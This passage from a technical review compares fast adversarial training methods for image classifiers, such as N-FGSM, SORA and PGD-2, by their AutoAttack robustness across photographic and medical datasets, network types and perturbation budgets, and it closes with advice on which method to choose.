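Pan and Yao also have a stake in the results, because they co-wrote the papers behind LIET and the three methods that start from shared patterns, as well as one of the attacks used for testing. LIET is the most robust fast method on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with 26.64% and 19.88%. People who reimplement their own method usually know its best settings but have to rely on published values for the others. The main result doesn't depend on this, because FGSM-PGI comes from a different group and is within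 0.4 points of LIET on all three datasets. The code and configurations are public, so others can check the settings.

The benchmark omits ATAS and predates SORA. It also covers only one perturbation budget and three datasets of everyday photographs, on which most of these methods had already been tuned, so it can't show how they perform at larger budgets or on unfamiliar data.

### The same settings on six datasets

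Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method isn't fast if each new dataset requires a search for workable settings. They trained the methods with the settings their inventors recommend, adjusted a few for new datasets, and kept SORA's settings fixed throughout. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent for PreAct ResNet-18. The budget is 8/255, except on the greyscale TissueMNIST, where it is 3/255. The figures are averages over three seeds, except on ImageNet-100.

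| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | TissueMNIST | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 42.48 | 0.00 | 14.95 | 0.12 | 1.03 | – |
| ZeroGrad | 43.05 | 20.81 | 14.86 | 0.01 | 1.21 | – |
| MultiGrad | 43.33 | 21.45 | 15.26 | 15.92 | 24.94 | – |
| GradAlign | 42.49 | 20.67 | 14.79 | 15.51 | 0.77 | – |
| ATAS | 37.25 | 17.17 | – | 0.00 | 0.94 | – |
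| N-FGSM | 43.95 | 21.75 | 15.77 | 48.15 | 1.90 | 15.52 |
| SORA | 43.83 | 21.56 | 15.38 | 47.06 | 35.54 | 18.56 |
| PGD-2 | 42.30 | 20.72 | 14.79 | 46.75 | 40.84 | – |
| PGD-10 | 46.15 | 22.88 | – | 48.56 | 50.70 | – |

On the first three datasets, most of the methods are within about a point of each other. They differ more on the two medical datasets, PathMNIST and TissueMNIST. ZeroGrad collapses on both, and the TissueMNIST averages for GradAlign and MultiGrad probably reflect a single robust run out of three. N-FGSM is excellent on TissueMNIST but fails on PathMNIST.

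N-FGSM's 1.90% on PathMNIST is worse than the score of a network that always predicts the most common class, which gets 18.64% with or without an attack. Several training runs produced such a network, including all three runs of the multi-step method TRADES with ResNet-18. So PathMNIST is difficult under this recipe for both single-step and multi-step methods.

SORA is slightly less robust than N-FGSM on four of the six datasets, so the evidence in its favor comes from the other two. The gap on PathMNIST is large and holds for all four convolutional networks that Teymourian and colleagues tested, with SORA scoring between 31.73% and 38.94% and N-FGSM between 1.90% and 18.98%. But they chose two of SORA's settings using this dataset, while N-FGSM ran with values chosen for other data.

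On ImageNet-100, SORA ran without tuning and was 3 points more robust than N-FGSM and almost 8 points more accurate on clean images. These results come from one run per method, and Tiny ImageNet doesn't show the same advantage, so repeating the comparison with several seeds would be useful.

All of these results come from SORA's own developers. They chose the medical datasets by size and number of classes, without an extensive search, and the TissueMNIST results don't favour SORA, which is evidence against deliberate selection. Their claim that SORA alone matches the best fast method everywhere is still too strong. With WideResNet-28-10 on Tiny ImageNet, SORA scored 14.31% and N-FGSM 16.58%, although SORA was 6 points more accurate on clean images. With SENet-18 on PathMNIST, ELLE beat SORA by 5 points.

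At least one published row also contains an error. The row for AAER, a penalty added to N-FGSM, lists average accuracies of 33.03% on clean images and 43.96% under AutoAttack, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An attack can't raise accuracy, so the same runs can't have produced both averages. The error doesn't affect the comparison between N-FGSM and SORA.

PGD-2 may be the most useful comparison for anyone with unfamiliar data. On PathMNIST, it was 3 to 9 points more robust than SORA on every convolutional network, but its clean accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower. PGD-10 was even more robust, but it needs far more computation.

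### Changing the network

A larger network exposes weaknesses that don't show up on an 18-layer one. With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, RS-FGSM and ZeroGrad both scored 0.00% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM scored 45.26% and SORA 44.96%. ZeroGrad's score is partly due to its settings, because Teymourian and colleagues dropped the smallest 35% of gradient entries, whereas Golgooni and colleagues had dropped 45% for a wide network. But ZeroGrad scored only 0.09% on CIFAR-100, where Teymourian and colleagues did use 45%.

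ATAS was much less robust in this comparison than in its inventors' experiments. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues had reported 81.22% clean accuracy and 45.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Teymourian and colleagues measured 87.23% and 38.06%. A weaker training attack would produce this combination of higher clean accuracy and lower robustness. ATAS sets its step size from the length of the gradient, which depends on how the code scales the pixels, so the same constants can give shorter steps in a different implementation. That would explain the difference, though neither paper tests it.

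ATAS also ran out of graphics memory on Tiny ImageNet. Storing one perturbation per image should take only about 5 GB, so the implementation probably caused this too. Huang and colleagues had trained on full ImageNet by storing shrunken perturbations.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, behave differently from convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. When Teymourian and colleagues trained ViT-Small, even plain FGSM stayed robust. It scored 21.91% under AutoAttack, compared with 21.52% for N-FGSM, 21.71% for SORA and 22.21% for PGD-2. PertAlign stayed near 1, so the loss remained nearly linear and training did not collapse. All of these networks were weak, with clean accuracy between 36% and 46%, because transformers usually need much more data.

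On PathMNIST, the transformer did collapse. FGSM training ended with 56.96% clean accuracy, 82.40% under the FGSM attack and 8.02% under AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM scored 7.47%, SORA 25.74% and PGD-2 43.09%. Transformers may be less prone to catastrophic overfitting, as Teymourian and colleagues suggest, but this result shows they are not immune.

### How much does tuning recover?

Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the other methods on PathMNIST, to answer the objection that those methods had been given poor settings. For these runs they report PGD-10 accuracy, which can greatly overestimate robustness on this dataset.

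For N-FGSM, a shorter gradient step worked best. The table lists clean accuracy and then PGD-10 accuracy, in per cent.

| Noise and step | PathMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 2ε, α = ε (default) | 74.86 / 18.84 | 79.05 / 48.73 |
| k = 3ε, α = ε | 62.71 / 20.59 | – |
| k = 2ε, α = 0.75ε | 59.42 / 27.61 | – |
| k = 2ε, α = 0.5ε | 85.16 / 37.08 | 86.57 / 39.84 |

Halving N-FGSM's step size doubles its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST and raises its clean accuracy by 10 points. SORA still does better on that dataset, averaging 43.56%. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowers N-FGSM's robustness by almost 9 points, so no single step size in this table suits both datasets. Increasing the noise helped much less than shortening the step, as de Jorge and colleagues had found with a wide network on SVHN.

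ZeroGrad improved steadily as it dropped more gradient entries but reached only 16.42% at a quantile of 0.9. GradAlign reached at most 8.65% across the five penalty weights tested. Both methods seem unsuited to the dataset, at least with this training schedule.

They say that the settings that work on CIFAR-10 don't overlap with those that work on PathMNIST, but ELLE is an exception. With a penalty weight of 4,000, it scored 43.08% on PathMNIST and 44.27% on CIFAR-10, within about a point of its best result on each. The stronger objection to ELLE is that it takes twice as long as SORA and uses three times the memory.

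Tuning uses up the time that a single-step method saves. An N-FGSM update needs 2 passes, a PGD-2 update needs 3 and a PGD-10 update needs 11. Two N-FGSM runs therefore take more computation than one PGD-2 run, and six take more than one PGD-10 run. In the benchmark's measured times, just four N-FGSM runs take longer than one PGD-10 run.

### Which method to choose

N-FGSM with its default settings is the sensible first choice for ordinary photographs at a budget of 8/255. It takes almost no more time or memory than plain FGSM, and both 2026 comparisons found it stable on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Weight averaging and a regular PGD check on held-out images are worth adding because they protect against a late collapse and require little extra work.

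If training can take a third longer than with N-FGSM, FGSM-PGI scores 1 to 2 points higher under AutoAttack, provided its stored perturbations fit in memory. If they don't, FGSM-CUAP keeps much of that gain on the CIFAR datasets, but it is only 0.4 points ahead of N-FGSM on Tiny ImageNet. PGD with averaged weights is the better choice when robustness matters more than computation. It scores 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than FGSM-PGI and stores no perturbations, but takes more than two and a half times as long. GradAlign is hard to recommend however much training time is available, because N-FGSM matches its robustness in much less time.

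On unfamiliar data, PGD-2 is the safer choice at moderate budgets, given its results on both medical datasets. SORA is the best candidate if even a third pass per update takes too much compute, although the evidence for its advantage on such data comes mainly from PathMNIST. If N-FGSM has already collapsed on a new dataset, switching to PGD-2 is likely to be a better use of compute than a long search for the right noise and step size.

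The best choice also depends on the perturbation budget. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM and SORA are practically equal, with 66.44% and 66.86% accuracy under PGD-10. At 12/255 they are equally robust, but SORA is 2.8 points more accurate on clean images (72.18% against 69.36%). At 16/255, N-FGSM is 2.1 points more robust, with 29.23%, while SORA is 6.5 points more accurate on clean images. At that budget, ATAS dropped to 8.86% and MultiGrad to zero. PGD-2 also collapsed there in de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, so a second gradient step is no longer safe.

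Zhao and colleagues note that clean accuracy also falls faster as the perturbation budget grows. N-FGSM's drops from 87.40% at 4/255 to 61.20% at 16/255, so it helps to decide how large a perturbation the model must withstand before choosing a method. The selected checkpoint then needs a final test with AutoAttack, because the failed ELLE run on CIFAR-10 would have looked robust if judged by PGD-10 accuracy alone.
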